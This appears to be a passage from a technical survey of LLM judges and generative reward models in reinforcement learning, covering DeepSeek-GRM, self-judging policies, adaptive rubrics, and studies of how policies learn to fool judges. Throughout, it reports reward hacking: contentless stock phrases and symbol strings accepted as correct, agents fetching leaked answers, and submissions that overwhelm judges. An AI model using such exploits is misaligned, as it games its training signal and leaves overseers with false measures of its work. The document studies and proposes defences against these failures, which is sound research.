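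The two methods combine their rewards differently. Wang, Liu and colleagues give no reward for good reasons if the verdict is wrong. STEP-GRM adds the two rewards, so a judge can earn reward even with the wrong verdict, and agreeing with the probe on every criterion earns as much as picking the right winner. STEP-GRM's gain in accuracy was also smaller. Its 4B judge averaged 79.7 percent on RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 78.3 percent when it was rewarded only for picking the right winner. The two studies differ in base models, data and one of their benchmarks, so these results don't show which method is better.

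Chen and colleagues also used their 8B judge to choose pairs for training a 7B policy with DPO. The policy's Arena-Hard score rose from 51.3 to 56.6, compared with 55.1 when a Skywork scalar model chose the pairs. They did not train a policy with the version of their judge that had learned only from winners, so they did not measure how much the policy benefits from supervising the judge's criteria.

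A method from October 2026 uses a limited number of human explanations to supervise a much larger dataset. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, had 12,000 comparisons with human explanations and 48,000 with only a preferred response. They trained one model to write the points that a good critique should cover and another to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the critique scores

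q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three of five points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. Omitting both would raise the score to 6/8, or 0.75, so the judge scores higher by leaving a point out than by getting it wrong. A critique earns this credit only if its verdict is correct, as in the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues.

EnGRICH outperformed rationale-consistency training on all seven benchmarks with both base models. But rationale-consistency training requires human explanations, so it could use only the 12,000 comparisons that had them. EnGRICH's advantage may therefore come partly from having five times as many training examples.

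## A model that judges its own training: from DeepSeek-GRM to DeepSeek-V4

Most of the judges described so far stayed fixed while the policy changed, although DeepSeek retrained its proof verifier as the prover improved. Another way to keep the judge up to date with the policy is to let the policy judge its own responses. In April 2025, DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-GRM, a separate judge. Within about a year, it had switched to using the policy as the judge for DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026.

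### Principles, critiques and scores

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built DeepSeek-GRM from Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. The judge reads a query with one or more responses and first writes principles, which are weighted criteria for that query. In one example, a user asked for an exam review of behavioral neuroscience with analogies. The judge gave weights of 30 percent each to the depth of the analogies and the coverage of the subject, and 20 percent each to clarity and engagement. It then wrote a critique of two responses and scored them 8 and 9 out of 10. A program extracts these scores as rewards. The program does not apply the weights, so they affect the rewards only if they influence the scores the judge writes.

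The judge's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 67.5 to 69.9 percent when it wrote principles. DeepSeek-GRM's principles also helped GPT-4o, which chose correctly in 78.1 percent of difficult chat comparisons with them, 76.1 percent without any principles and 75.9 percent with principles it wrote itself.

Training had two stages. In the first, an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote three judgments for each query in a set of preference data. The team discarded judgments that did not give the best response the highest score. It also dropped queries as too easy if all three judgments were right. The team generated some additional judgments by telling the model which response was best, but some of these contained shortened critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. It then fine-tuned the judge on 186,000 selected judgments and about 1.07 million ordinary instruction examples.

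The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on 237,000 examples. The judge wrote four judgments per example, and each earned a reward of 1 if it gave the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise. The reward did not assess the principles or critiques. A strong KL penalty kept the output in the right format. When the penalty was weak, the judge's accuracy collapsed on some kinds of prompt, such as ordinary chat.

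### Adding up several judgments

DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same responses several times, with new principles each time and the responses in shuffled order, then sum each response's scores to get its final reward. In one published case, the task was to write a JavaScript function that lists a number sequence. Response 1 added a wrong term at odd positions, while response 2 was correct.

| Judgment | Response 1 | Response 2 | Filter's rating |
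|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Third | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Sum | 20 | 27 | |

In the first judgment, the model wrote that both responses contained an error and gave them equal scores. The sum of the three scores is still higher for the correct response. Summing also makes ties less likely, because the sum can take 28 values and a single score only ten.

The ratings in the last column come from a meta RM, a discriminative model that takes the query, the responses and one judgment as input and estimates whether the judgment is right. The team trained it on judgments labeled by whether they gave the best response the top score. By default, only the top-rated half of the judgments count toward the sum. If the filter kept the second and third judgments here, the totals would be 12 and 19.

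The next table gives average accuracy on the four benchmarks in percent.

| Judgments | Sum of all | Sum of the best half |
|---|---|---|
| 1, sampled at random | 67.9 | |
| 1, most probable token at each step | 69.9 | |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Summing 32 judgments beats a single sampled judgment by 3.1 points, but 2 of those points only make up for the accuracy lost by sampling at random instead of taking the most probable judgment. Compared with the most probable judgment, summing 32 adds 1.1 points, and the filter adds another 1.8. Most of the gain comes from the first eight judgments.

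Reinforcement learning helped mainly when the team combined judgments. It raised accuracy from 69.3 to 70.6 percent with eight judgments, but only from 67.8 to 67.9 percent with a single sampled judgment.

DeepSeek's best judge of 2025 still depended on a discriminative model, the filter, which seems to bring in some of the strengths and weaknesses of a scalar reward model. Using only the filter's top pick from the 32 judgments, instead of the sum of all 32, raised accuracy on PPE Correctness from 60.4 to 65.2 percent but lowered it from 69.7 to 65.2 percent on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. A Bradley–Terry model that the team trained from the same base was likewise strong on PPE Correctness (66.7 percent) and weak on RMB (57.9 percent).

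Scoring all the responses together saves computation compared with scoring each one separately. With eight responses and eight votes, the judge makes 8 judgments instead of 64. On the parts of RMB with several responses per query, showing the judge the whole list instead of pairs changed accuracy by at most half a point. But Liu, Wang and colleagues tested only how well the judge chose between finished responses, and left its use in policy training to future work.

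### The policy as judge in DeepSeek-V4

For its next major model, DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models on hard-to-verify tasks (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Instead, it prepared rubric-guided training data and had the policy act as the GenRM. The same network writes responses and evaluates them, and reinforcement learning trains both skills.

DeepSeek says that letting the model use its own reasoning ability when it judges makes the scores highly robust. It also says the model needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because it can generalize from them to other complex tasks.

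DeepSeek calls the resulting performance superior, but in its account of the GenRM it reports no ablations (experiments that remove or replace one component to measure its effect). DeepSeek does not compare the shared judge with a separate one or with a scalar model, or explain how it rewards the judging. It could have used the reward of 1 or −1 from DeepSeek-GRM, but a rubric would also allow a reward for each criterion.

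The judge influences the released model indirectly. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. It then trained a single model on its own text, adjusting its output probabilities to match those of the specialists. If a specialist had learned to exploit the judge, the final model could learn the same behavior without receiving a reward from that judge.

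*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on DeepSeek's September release, adds no evidence on this question. DeepSeek introduced no new post-training algorithms for that model and credits essentially all of the gains to better training data and environments. It also trained the model to create its own tasks, each with a problem, an environment and a way to check the result, and rewarded it for tasks that were difficult and free of critical flaws.

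### Anchoring the judge to checkable tasks

The Chinese company Moonshot AI described a similar arrangement in 2025 when it announced Kimi K2, a model with one trillion parameters. K2 acts as its own critic on tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a research report. Moonshot first trained it to judge responses using preference data. During reinforcement learning, the critic compares K2's responses in pairs and ranks them using three sets of rubrics. The first contains general values for an assistant, the second is meant to prevent reward hacking, and the third was written by human annotators for particular kinds of task. The critic can weigh most of these rubrics against its own judgment, but Moonshot can make some mandatory.

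To keep the critic accurate, Moonshot continually updates it on K2's latest responses to tasks that programs can check. Suppose K2 writes two solutions to a math problem and a program finds that only the first is correct. The critic should prefer the first, and training can correct it if it chose the second. A critic that approved everything would do badly on such examples.

Moonshot expects this to improve judgment on essays and advice as well. An experiment with DeepSeek-GRM gives that expectation some support. When Liu, Wang and colleagues removed math examples with rule-checked labels from the judge's training data, its accuracy fell from 78.3 to 70.4 percent on difficult chat comparisons and from 88.0 to 85.3 percent on safety, though it rose from 94.1 to 96.1 percent on easier chat. But in the Mix-GRM experiments described earlier, first training a judge to solve problems made it less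 accurate on preferences. Moonshot doesn't report how much its updates improved K2's critic on uncheckable tasks.

Rules can also determine part of the reward. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the policy predicts what an environment will return after an action, and it could raise a judge's score by inserting praise of its own prediction. *Qwen-AgentWorld* therefore bases part of the reward on a rule-based check, where such praise does not raise the score. This limits what the policy can gain from a biased judge but does not correct the judge, which Moonshot's updates aim to do.

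Either anchor is only as reliable as its checks. While training V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek often saw agents attempt reward hacking, for example by getting answers leaked through servers that distribute software packages. A critic trained on such successes would learn to approve them.

### Changing the reward without changing the judge

A reward can also adapt while the model that computes it stays fixed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, trained Qwen3-4B on writing and roleplay with a frozen Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. Every five training steps, an AI agent called the designer examined recent responses and their scores, looked for a failure in the reward and proposed several repairs.

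A repair can change the criteria, how the judge scores them, or how the scores combine. Adding a criterion may have little effect on its own. For example, if a response scores 9 on four criteria and 1 on a new criterion for evidence because its statistics have no support, its average only falls from 9 to 7.4. Subtracting 5 points for unsupported statistics would instead lower its score from 9 to 4.

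EvoRS then scores the same recent responses with the current reward and with each proposed repair. It adopts the repair that best fixes the failure while preserving the rewards of good responses and useful reward differences between responses to the same prompt. If no repair helps, EvoRS keeps the current reward.

The table compares EvoRS with other ways of using rubrics. "Quality" is the average score from three language models that took no part in training. "Hacking" is the percentage of responses with predefined signs of reward hacking, which the designer never saw.

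| Reward used in training | Writing quality | Writing hacking | Roleplay quality | Roleplay hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 7.7 | 60.9 | 6.1 |
| One fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 13.8 | 59.9 | 7.4 |
| One fixed rubric per prompt | 56.5 | 14.7 | 60.0 | 8.5 |
| Criteria added from new responses | 56.2 | 11.0 | 59.6 | 9.6 |
| Rubrics from comparing responses | 56.4 | 10.1 | 58.6 | 8.8 |
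| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5 | 65.7 | 5.3 |

On writing, EvoRS leads by only half a point in quality, but it is the only method that reduced hacking. On roleplay, every other method left the policy slightly worse than before training, while EvoRS improved it by 4.8 points.

Li, Chen and colleagues also trained a new policy using EvoRS's final reward from the start. It scored 56.3 on writing and 60.6 on roleplay, well below EvoRS on roleplay. The team therefore could not have matched EvoRS just by writing the final reward in advance. That reward may have targeted faults of an already trained policy and been less able to separate good responses from bad ones early in training. When EvoRS could change only the criteria, the policy scored only slightly higher, with 56.6 on writing and 61.2 on roleplay.

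*Reward Engine* (2026), which concerns agents that use tools, is more cautious. It tests a reward on counterexamples before use, accepts a repair only after checking it against earlier cases, and then freezes the reward while it is in use. This keeps scores comparable, but the reward cannot be changed to block a new exploit until the next revision. EvoRS also leaves the reward unchanged between revisions, but only for five steps.

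### Do shared weights mean shared errors?

One reason to train the judge alongside the policy is that the policy can learn to exploit a fixed judge. Raychev and colleagues, for example, saw one policy's gold rating fall from 803 to 501 as training against a fixed judge continued. A judge that trains on the policy's latest responses may learn to recognize new exploits before they become common. A policy that gets better at solving problems may also get better at judging solutions, since the two abilities are usually correlated. Using one network for both roles also avoids training and storing a second large model.

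The argument against using the same model as policy and judge is that it may accept its own mistakes as correct. If the model has learned a false historical date, it may write the date in a response and then approve it as judge. DeepSeek's math prover was similarly lenient when grading its own proofs.

Sharing weights also gives the policy a second way to raise its reward, as *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains. Let π(y | x) be the probability of response y to prompt x, r(x, y) the judge's score and J the average reward. If both π and r depend on the same parameters, the gradient of J with respect to those parameters has two parts:

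∇J = E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)] + E[∇r(x, y)]

Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses. The first part makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the second raises the scores of responses the policy already writes. With a separate judge, the second part is zero because the policy's parameters do not affect r. GRPO normally treats rewards as fixed numbers and leaves the second part out. Even without it, when the policy is its own judge, an update meant to change the responses also changes the weights that produce the scores, so the judge can become more lenient as a side effect.

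In the *Soft-SVeRL* experiments, simple training with shared weights lowered the policy's IFEval score by about 19 points over 400 steps, leaving it well below the starting model's score. The expected failure in this setup is a judge that approves everything. A related form of training rewards an answer for matching the majority of the policy's own answers. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites several works in which self-rewarded training eventually led to reward hacking or collapse.

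The designs of DeepSeek-V4 and K2 won't necessarily fail in these ways, because both add information from outside the model. DeepSeek-V4 uses some human annotations, and K2 uses checkable tasks. If half of the labeled responses are bad, a judge that approves everything is right only half the time, so training on those labels discourages leniency. The labels offer less protection on tasks they don't cover, so a judge could stay strict about algebra while becoming lenient about invented sources in an essay.

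EvoRS shows that a reward can adapt as the policy changes without sharing the policy's weights, so evidence that adaptation helps does not show that sharing weights helps. To separate the two effects, researchers could train the same policy three times, each time starting the judge as a copy of the policy.

| Judge | Learns from new responses | Shares the policy's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | No | No |
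| Updated separate copy | Yes | No |
| The policy itself | Yes | Yes |

All three runs should use the same prompts and amount of computation, and both updated judges should learn from the same labels. Comparing the first two policies would show the effect of updating the judge, and comparing the last two would show the effect of sharing weights. The gold evaluator would have to be people or a strong model from another family.

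The researchers should also test each judge on problems whose solutions were kept out of training, using wrong answers from the policy and equally plausible wrong answers from other models. If the shared judge accepted 20 percent of the policy's wrong answers but 8 percent of the others, while the separate judge accepted 8 percent of both, sharing weights would be the likely cause of the difference. If both judges accepted the policy's wrong answers equally often and the policy that judged itself earned higher independent grades, the evidence would favor DeepSeek's design.

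## How policies learn to fool judges that hold the correct answer

Many judges given a reference answer still accept replies that contain no answer, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

Researchers discovered this failure by accident while training a 7B policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, despite a small KL penalty. When tested on 5,000 new questions, the trained policy answered 94 percent of them with the same stock phrase, which announces a line of reasoning and then stops. The judge accepted about 90 percent of the policy's replies.

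Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten replies that contained no answer. Some were blank or a single punctuation mark, and the others were short phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The table gives false-positive rates in percent on five sets of questions, three in mathematics and two in general subjects.

| Judge | Average | Highest for one reply on one set |
|---|---|---|
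| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| 7B judge from *Crossing the Reward Bridge* | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues' 7B judge | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 72B judge accepted far more of these replies than the 7B and 14B judges. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge solves the problem itself and then compares the reference answer with its own solution, overlooking the policy's reply. Removing the question from the prompt cut the 72B judge's average acceptance rate on school math from 87.6 percent to zero, which fits this explanation. On one of the general sets, the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent, and there a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

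Prompting chat models to write out their reasoning did not reliably help either. With reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts, the 72B judge's rate fell from 66.8 to 50.9 percent, but the 7B judge's rose from 12.6 to 40.4. These results don't test ByteDance's reasoning verifier, which ByteDance trained for the task and expected to be harder to hack.

### Training a judge to reject them

Zhao and colleagues propose showing the judge examples of such replies during training. They started with the 160,000 verdicts used to train the 7B judge in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* and sampled 20,000 of the questions. GPT-4o mini wrote a worked solution to each, and they kept only the first sentence, which usually restates the task. They labeled all 20,000 sentences as wrong and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined data.

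The resulting judge accepted 0.1 percent of the contentless replies, although none of the ten had appeared in its training data. Most of the improvement over the untrained 7B model came from the original 160,000 verdicts, which had already lowered the rate from 12.6 to 1.1 percent. The new examples helped more in the worst case, lowering the rate from 11.5 to 2.9 percent. They did not make the judge too strict, since its agreement with people on ordinary answers (Cohen's κ) was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without.

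Gupta and Joshi point out that no policy has trained against this judge. They cite another team that did test a similar remedy in GRPO training, using judges fine-tuned on replies known to fool them. Average false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judges recurred. But a new search found other replies that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time.

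### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained the same 7B policy against several verifiers. In most of their runs, a rule-based program checked each answer first, and a language model judged only the answers the program rejected. This arrangement doesn't protect against contentless replies, because the program rejects them and they go to the judge.

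Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one judge, a 1.5B reasoning model from DeepSeek, on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. On a fixed set of answers that the program had not accepted, the judge then recognized 62 percent of the correct answers, up from 49 percent. Of the answers it accepted, 73 percent were correct, up from 68 percent.

The fine-tuned judge did worse than the original as a source of reward. For about 450 iterations, the training reward stayed close to the reward from GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues used as their gold evaluator. Then the training reward jumped while the GPT-4o reward fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit either a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text.

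The same thing happened on two other sets of problems. The table gives each policy's best score during training, so it leaves out the collapse that followed. General-verifier is a 1.5B judge from another team. The first two rows show average accuracy on six math benchmarks, and the last shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

| Training problems | Before training | Program only | Program and general-verifier | Program and fine-tuned judge | Fine-tuned judge's reward splits from GPT-4o's |
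|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (math) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 | about iteration 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 (math) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 | about step 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science and other subjects) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 | about step 200 |

Checking against GPT-4o may understate the damage, since GPT-4o also accepts some contentless replies. It is a good check on ordinary answers, where its agreement with human annotators has a κ of 0.93.

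With the original 1.5B judge, the policy reached 57.3 percent on the math benchmarks and showed no sign of reward hacking. Yet in a separate test on 471 problems, that judge accepted 23.6 percent of replies made only of symbols, compared with 29.5 percent after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues suggest their policy was too weak to find the original judge's flaws.

Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify-3B, which accepted at most about 1 percent of the main kinds of contentless reply. The training reward never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004. They recommend discriminative verifiers, among which they count xVerify, partly because such verifiers write no reasoning that a reply could steer. But xVerify writes its verdict as a word, so in this report's terms it is a generative reward model without a rationale. Most of the judges in the first table also answered in one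 word, and several were easy to fool, so xVerify's training probably matters more than its lack of a rationale.

### Exposure

A judge may accept many kinds of contentless reply, and its false-positive rates alone do not show which kind a policy will learn to use. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, reason that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge then rewards it. They call the product of the two rates the pattern's exposure:

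exposure = p × FPR

Here p is the share of the policy's responses that follow the pattern before training, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses per training step gives the expected number of rewarded responses.

Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step. It produces pattern A in 2 percent of them and pattern B in 0.5 percent.

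| Pattern | Policy's rate | False-positive rate | Exposure | Rewarded responses per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.61 | 0.0122 | 3.1 |
| B | 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.0045 | 1.2 |

Lyu and colleagues would predict that the policy exploits A first, because A earns almost three times as many rewards at the start. An audit of the judge alone would instead identify B as the greater danger. Lyu and colleagues also found that exploitation begins at a step roughly equal to 280 divided by the number of rewarded responses per step, which gives about step 90 for pattern A.

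### Testing the prediction

To test this, Lyu and colleagues needed a policy that produced such patterns often enough, but theirs, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never did so by itself. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of the study's 14 patterns, most of which came from Huang and colleagues. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, it would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 such responses per step on average.

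They therefore seeded the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the examples, with a different share in each of three versions of the policy. Because each judge's false-positive rates stayed the same, comparing the versions isolates the effect of how often the policy produces a pattern.

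Lyu and colleagues audited seven judges on 471 math problems and used each as the only reward in 300-step GRPO runs without a KL penalty. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, served as the gold evaluator. Of the 36 main runs, 33 started from a seeded policy and 3 from an unseeded one. Twelve of the seeded runs used easy problems, which the policy had solved in five to seven of eight attempts, and the other 21 used hard ones, which it had solved once or twice. The team counted a pattern as exploited once the judge's false acceptances of it, as a share of all test responses, had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

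The policy exploited its judge in 12 runs. Six further runs had only two seeded patterns each, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the fine-tuning data. The team chose these pairs so that exposure would predict that the policy would exploit one pattern first, while either the false-positive rate or the policy's rate would predict the other. The next table shows how often each measure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited.

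| Prediction based on | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Runs with two patterns (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 |
| Policy's rate alone | 2 | 4 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first pattern the policy exploited ranked highest on the product of the two rates but not on either rate alone. The 12 runs are not fully independent because they started from only three versions of the policy. Six later runs each started from a different version, and the team recorded its predictions for them in advance.

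Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting whether a policy exploits a pattern at all. When one exploited pattern was compared with one unexploited pattern, exposure ranked the exploited one higher 97.4 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for the false-positive rate.

These results help explain why Huang and colleagues' policy exploited the fine-tuned judge and not the original. Lyu and colleagues trained the same seeded policies on hard problems against both judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on 63 and 61 percent of problems, and the original accepted them on 13 and 37 percent. The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs, but exploited the original only in the one run where the exposure was high enough. The fine-tuned judge was again more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, at 97.9 percent compared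 with 93.3 percent for the original.

### Hard problems

All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, where GRPO gives a rare accepted response a large advantage. Training also favors a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. Early in training, the judges that were easy to fool accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. Pattern A, which the judge accepts 61 percent of the time, would therefore be accepted much more often than average on a hard problem but no more often than average on an easy one.

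The two groups of problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests a judge that seems safe on easy problems could fail on harder ones.

### Blocking one pattern

Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one pattern, and the policy still learned to exploit the judge in all four. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate in an audit, but the policy had been exploiting a different pattern and did so again. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before the policy switched to another.

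Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern exploited in three of these four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30 percent of problems, barely above its 26 percent acceptance rate for all responses, so the pattern offered little advantage in training.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar result for program-based verifiers. Repairs that removed the same number of errors led to policies whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 points. Reward hacking also increased when a policy could exploit the same error on more prompts. Contentless replies are an extreme case, since a policy can give the same one to any question.

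Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first, and another may replace it. Two of the runs with two patterns had numbers close to those in the example above. In one, the policy began to exploit the pattern like A at step 50 and the one like B at step 70, and by step 300 the second had replaced the first. Once most responses follow pattern A, the judge accepts about 61 percent of them, so only a pattern it accepts more often can still become more common. A high false-positive rate therefore matters more later in training, provided the policy still produces the pattern.

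### How much damage an error does

Some grading errors are worse for a policy than others. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to an exact checker for arithmetic problems. Because they chose the errors, they could measure true accuracy throughout.

In one run the checker also accepted any response that contained a certain polite opening word, and in another it also accepted any response that mentioned Python. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3 percent in the first run and 0.6 percent in the second, compared with 85.6 percent with the exact checker. The polite word did limited harm because the policy could add it to otherwise sound reasoning. To mention Python, the policy began writing code it could not run and making up the output.

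Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by comparing the exact checker's scores for responses that contain the trigger with its scores for other responses to the same problem. When a trigger is common before training, training collapses if the responses containing it score below average, and accuracy usually stops improving too early if they score above average. A trigger that is rare and appears with wrong answers tends to disappear. Contentless replies are always wrong, so by this account training should collapse when the policy produces them often and be unaffected when it hardly ever does. The seeded and unseeded runs of Lyu and colleagues fit both predictions.

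Lowering a checker's false-positive rate can even make the policy less accurate. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the policy's accuracy leveled off when the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one. When the checker instead accepted nearby wrong answers only on one side of the correct one, it made fewer errors at first, but the policy ended up less accurate, probably because training now pushed it to overestimate or underestimate.

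Having the exact checker supply the reward in one step out of ten prevented most of the loss from errors that would otherwise have made accuracy level off. Preventing a collapse required the exact checker in every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A reply with no content cannot be combined with reasoning in this way.

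### Unseeded policies and newer judges

In three unseeded runs, Lyu and colleagues found no exploitation within 300 steps, even though they used the judge that was easiest to fool. The whole experiment covered only one 1.5B policy, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and 14 known patterns. A larger policy might find other patterns. The seeding was also artificial, and it was heavy in the main runs.

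But policies found such flaws without seeding in the runs of Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues. One likely reason is scale. Huang and colleagues' policy wrote 8,192 responses per batch, so it produced more responses in ten batches than Lyu and colleagues' policy did in a full run. The kind of reply may also matter. Many ordinary solutions begin with the sort of phrase that took over in Zhao and colleagues' run, so that policy only had to stop early.

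*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes another unseeded case. Its verifier compares an agent's actions with reference actions and uses a language model for the checks that a program cannot make. An agent trained with this verifier as its reward learned to fill its submissions with increasingly complex material, which overwhelmed the judge and led to false positives. Adding a general check of style stopped the problem.

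An audit tests a judge and its prompt together. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B accepted one stock phrase on at most 24 percent of the problems in any set. When Lyu and colleagues used a different prompt, the same model accepted the phrase on 86 percent. Their prompt left out the question. Leaving it out had made judges harder to fool in the earlier tests, so that remedy does not work with every prompt.

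Newer judges leave a policy less to exploit. Lyu and colleagues also audited Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, which accepted one pattern on 1.5 percent of problems, another on 0.4 percent and the other 12 on none. Even a heavily seeded policy would have earned fewer than 0.17 false rewards per step, so they did not train a policy against it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from the same year, accepted almost nothing except one pattern, which it accepted on 84.7 percent of problems. Its average false-positive rate over all 14 patterns would be only about 6 percent. The policy still exploited this judge when the pattern it usually accepted made up 4 percent of the fine-tuning data, but not when it made up 0.3 percent.

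## How policies learn to fool judges without a reference

A judge without a reference answer must decide whether a solution is correct using only the problem and the solution itself. Wang (2026) studied what happens when policies train against such judges on school math problems in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. Wang withheld the correct answers from the judges but gave them to a program that measured each policy's true accuracy during training.

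In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The task is to find the total. A 1.5B policy correctly worked out 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. A 7B judge accepted the solution and gave it a reward of 0.82 out of 1.

### Crossing judges with policies

Wang asked whether how fast and how far a policy learns to fool its judge depends on the gap in ability between the two, or only on the judge's own ability. Wang quotes earlier work that points to the gap, in which hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Replacing a judge with a stronger one can't separate the two explanations, because it also changes the gap. Wang therefore combined several judges with two policies, so that some pairings had similar gaps but different judges.

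The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, which solved 33 and 61 percent of 200 test problems before reinforcement learning. The eight judges were ordinary chat models of 0.6B to 8B parameters. Each answered "Yes" or "No" without a rationale, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "Yes". The policies trained with GRPO for at least 150 steps, without a KL penalty, while the judges stayed fixed.

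To measure a judge's ability, Wang used the AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. Wang also set a threshold at which each judge accepted 80 percent of the policy's correct answers before training, and then tracked the false-positive rate (FPR) at that threshold. The fooled fraction is

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

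where FPR₀ is the rate before training. For the smaller policy and the 3B Qwen judge, the rate rose from 0.265 to about 0.86, so h was about 0.81.

The table shows 7 of the 12 pairings. "Accepted" is the share of test answers that the judge accepts, and the last column is the mean of h over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Policy | AUC | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Accepted, start → step 150 | Estimated step at which h reaches 0.5 | Late h |
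|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 192 | 0.37 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 44 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 25 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 37 | 0.65 |
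| Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 90 | 0.41 |

With the 3B Qwen judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while its accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. At least 42 percent of the accepted answers were therefore wrong at the start, and at least 73 percent at the end. No pairing's average accuracy rose by more than 0.04 at any point in training.

### Ordinary mistakes

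Wang read 220 responses that the judges had accepted and the program had marked as wrong. The first error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step, in 127 responses, an arithmetic mistake in 54, and a misreading of the problem in 28. Most of the remaining 11 were correct answers that the program had misread, or answers that followed a reasonable reading of an ambiguous problem. The policies had not learned to get wrong answers accepted by writing more. With the 3B Qwen judge, accepted wrong answers averaged 124 tokens and rejected ones 146.

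Such mistakes are common before training, so the policies didn't need the seeding that Lyu and colleagues used. In the first steps with the 3B Qwen judge, about three quarters of the smaller policy's responses were wrong. At a false-positive rate of 0.265, the judge would accept about 13 wrong responses out of the 64 in each step, and roughly as many correct ones.

Training then raises the scores of these mistakes. For one problem about the populations of three cities, the untrained policy wrote two wrong solutions, and the judge accepted one with a score of 0.32. By step 22, the policy gave a different wrong solution, which included the calculation 3 × 2000 − 500 = 550 and scored 0.68.

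### Training with true labels

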